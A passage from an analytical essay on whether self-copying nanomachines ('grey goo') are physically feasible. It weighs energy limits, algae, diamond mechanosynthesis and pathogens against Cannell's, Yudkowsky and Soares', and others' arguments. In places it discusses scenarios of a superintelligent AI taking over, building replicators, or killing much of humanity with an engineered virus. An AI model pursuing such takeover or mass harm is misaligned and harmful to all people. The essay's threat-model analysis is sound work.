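These ratios leave out the energy needed to make the letters and amino acids. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) gives a similar result for proteins, about one order of magnitude above the Landauer limit.

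The true minimum may be higher than the one calculated from the number of bits. *Copying Life*, from the Center for Systems Biology Dresden, describes a physical model with a sharp boundary between accurate and random copying, in which accurate copying requires a minimum amount of energy. *The thermodynamics of computational copying in biochemical systems* (Ouldridge, Govern and ten Wolde, 2015) studies a simpler kind of copying, in which a cell records the state of a receptor on its surface. It proves that the usual chemical network for this can never reach the thermodynamic limit, however slowly it runs, but stays close unless the record has to be extremely accurate. If Norton is right about thermal noise, DNA copying is within a factor of two of the minimum for a step with billion-to-one odds of success.

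Whole cells are also efficient. Jeremy England, whose work the accelerationists cite, calculated in 2013 that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium releases less than six times the minimum heat possible for something that grows as fast and lasts as long. Cannell is therefore roughly right about copying and growth, where an ideal design might be about ten times as efficient.

He is wrong about photosynthesis, which supplies nearly all of the biosphere's energy. Most crops store only 1% or 2% of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels convert more than 20% into electricity. A replicator would lose some of that advantage when it turned electricity into chemical fuel, but probably not all of it. Drexler's original warning included artificial plants that crowd out real ones with leaves "no more efficient than today's solar cells".

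Freitas also seems to overestimate how efficiently plants use energy. He calculates that the biosphere uses 38 megajoules to capture each kilogram of carbon, and takes this as a sign that early nanotechnology is unlikely to do much better. But sugar contains about 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, so his figure appears to count only the energy that plants store, not the much larger amount of sunlight they waste.

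### Why matching biology might be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are already solar-powered factories, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, that copy themselves in less than a day, or in just over two hours for one recently developed strain. Algae also contain ribosomes, which can build almost any protein if they receive the right instructions. Even if Cannell were right about every process in the cell, a superintelligence that learned to give those instructions could do a great deal without using energy more efficiently than algae do.

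They also regard biology as a lower bound on what is possible. Evolution can reach a design only through small changes that are each useful at the time, so it misses many simple inventions. By their count, a freely rotating wheel has evolved only three times, always at the molecular scale. They cite the vertebrate eye as an example of bad design, because its nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot. Cannell answers that this arrangement is now viewed more favourably and may even be better than the alternative. Even if he is right about the eye, their general claim about evolution could still hold.

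A machine can also be better in ways other than energy efficiency. In 1998 Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire container that would hold oxygen at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. In theory, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real red blood cell of the same volume. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work. But its advantage comes from the strength of the material, which Cannell's argument doesn't cover.

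Algae, however, have existed for over a billion years without overrunning the biosphere, because they run short of nutrients and other organisms eat them. A machine no better than algae would face the same problems. To overrun the biosphere, it would need some further advantage, such as being indigestible. This advantage need not involve energy, so Cannell's claim doesn't rule it out, but the existence of algae doesn't show that it is achievable.

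Yudkowsky and Soares say their case for danger doesn't depend on any of this. In their book's takeover story, they avoid assuming that an AI can build things atom by atom.

### Objections from chemistry and engineering

The best reasons to doubt grey goo come from chemistry and engineering rather than thermodynamic limits. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes stiff, diamond-like machines that put atoms in place mechanically. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley objected that there would not be enough room for the machine's "fingers", and that atoms would stick to them. In his book *Soft Machines*, the physicist Richard Jones questioned whether such a machine could position atoms precisely enough despite thermal motion. He thinks imitating the soft, wet machinery of cells is more promising.

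Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, thinks that Drexler won the argument with Smalley and had already answered most of Jones's points. Researchers can move single atoms. In 2003 a Japanese team used a microscope tip to remove individual silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, at 78 kelvin. But Rintamaki found only a handful of relevant published experiments, and nobody has built a motor this way, let alone a machine that can copy itself.

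In the 2000s, Freitas and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle helped lead a project to build a working nanofactory, which the computational physicist who writes as titotal describes in *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. Much of the project's theoretical work concerned one small step, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In an early simulation, the better of two tools failed four times out of five, but in a later, more detailed simulation it succeeded every time. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got only a few blurry images of the surface, and switched to silicon.

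In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. AI does far more research now than it did then, so that timeline deserves little weight. But an AI would probably still have to test its designs in a laboratory, as titotal argued, because exact simulation of these reactions is far too demanding for any computer. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some testing would be necessary, but don't expect it to take a superintelligence long.

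The blogger bhauth goes further in *grey goo is unlikely*, arguing that each proposed improvement on cells is impossible, useless or already present in some organism. For example, bhauth argues that a replicator needs water inside because the parts of a dry machine would clump together, and that building diamond requires a vacuum and chemicals reactive enough to destroy any enzyme. Some of the points involve energy, such as the power that microscopic vacuum pumps would use. But bhauth is arguing that such a machine would lose out to ordinary life, and no law of physics sets how well it must perform to compete.

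One commenter replied that bhauth considers each change separately, and that several changes together might avoid the problems. An AI could also use modified living cells for growth and dry machinery only for special products. That reply is reasonable, but nobody has shown a combination that works.

### When the mass is small

Energy limits how much replicators can build, how fast they can build it and how well they can avoid detection. If building replicators takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, the fuel in all living things would be enough to build only about 10^15 kilograms of them, a fifth of the mass consumed. Replicators would need years to use that fuel without obvious warming, because using it in weeks would heat the planet by many degrees.

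All three limits weaken as the mass gets smaller. Freitas recognized this when he considered replicators that multiply quietly up to a certain number, then stop copying themselves and only destroy. Killing an organism takes much less energy than rebuilding it as something else.

Pathogens are the clearest existing case. Scientists estimated in 2021 that all the coronavirus particles in the world's infected people at any one time weighed between 100 grams and 10 kilograms. Even at 100 megajoules per kilogram, making 10 kilograms would take 10^9 joules, about the electricity an average American home uses in ten days. Infected people supply that energy from their food.

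Cannell accepts that an AI could kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, but sets this aside because it is outside the scenario he is criticizing. He also expects people to be very hard to kill this way, mostly because biology is so efficient. A commenter replied that evolution selects viruses for spreading, which often means keeping their hosts alive, so the deadliness of natural viruses is a poor guide to how deadly a designed one could be. Despite dismissing grey goo, bhauth also considers artificial pathogens a major concern.

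Freitas's infrared satellites would not detect an outbreak like this. People would have to find it by testing patients, sewage or the air.
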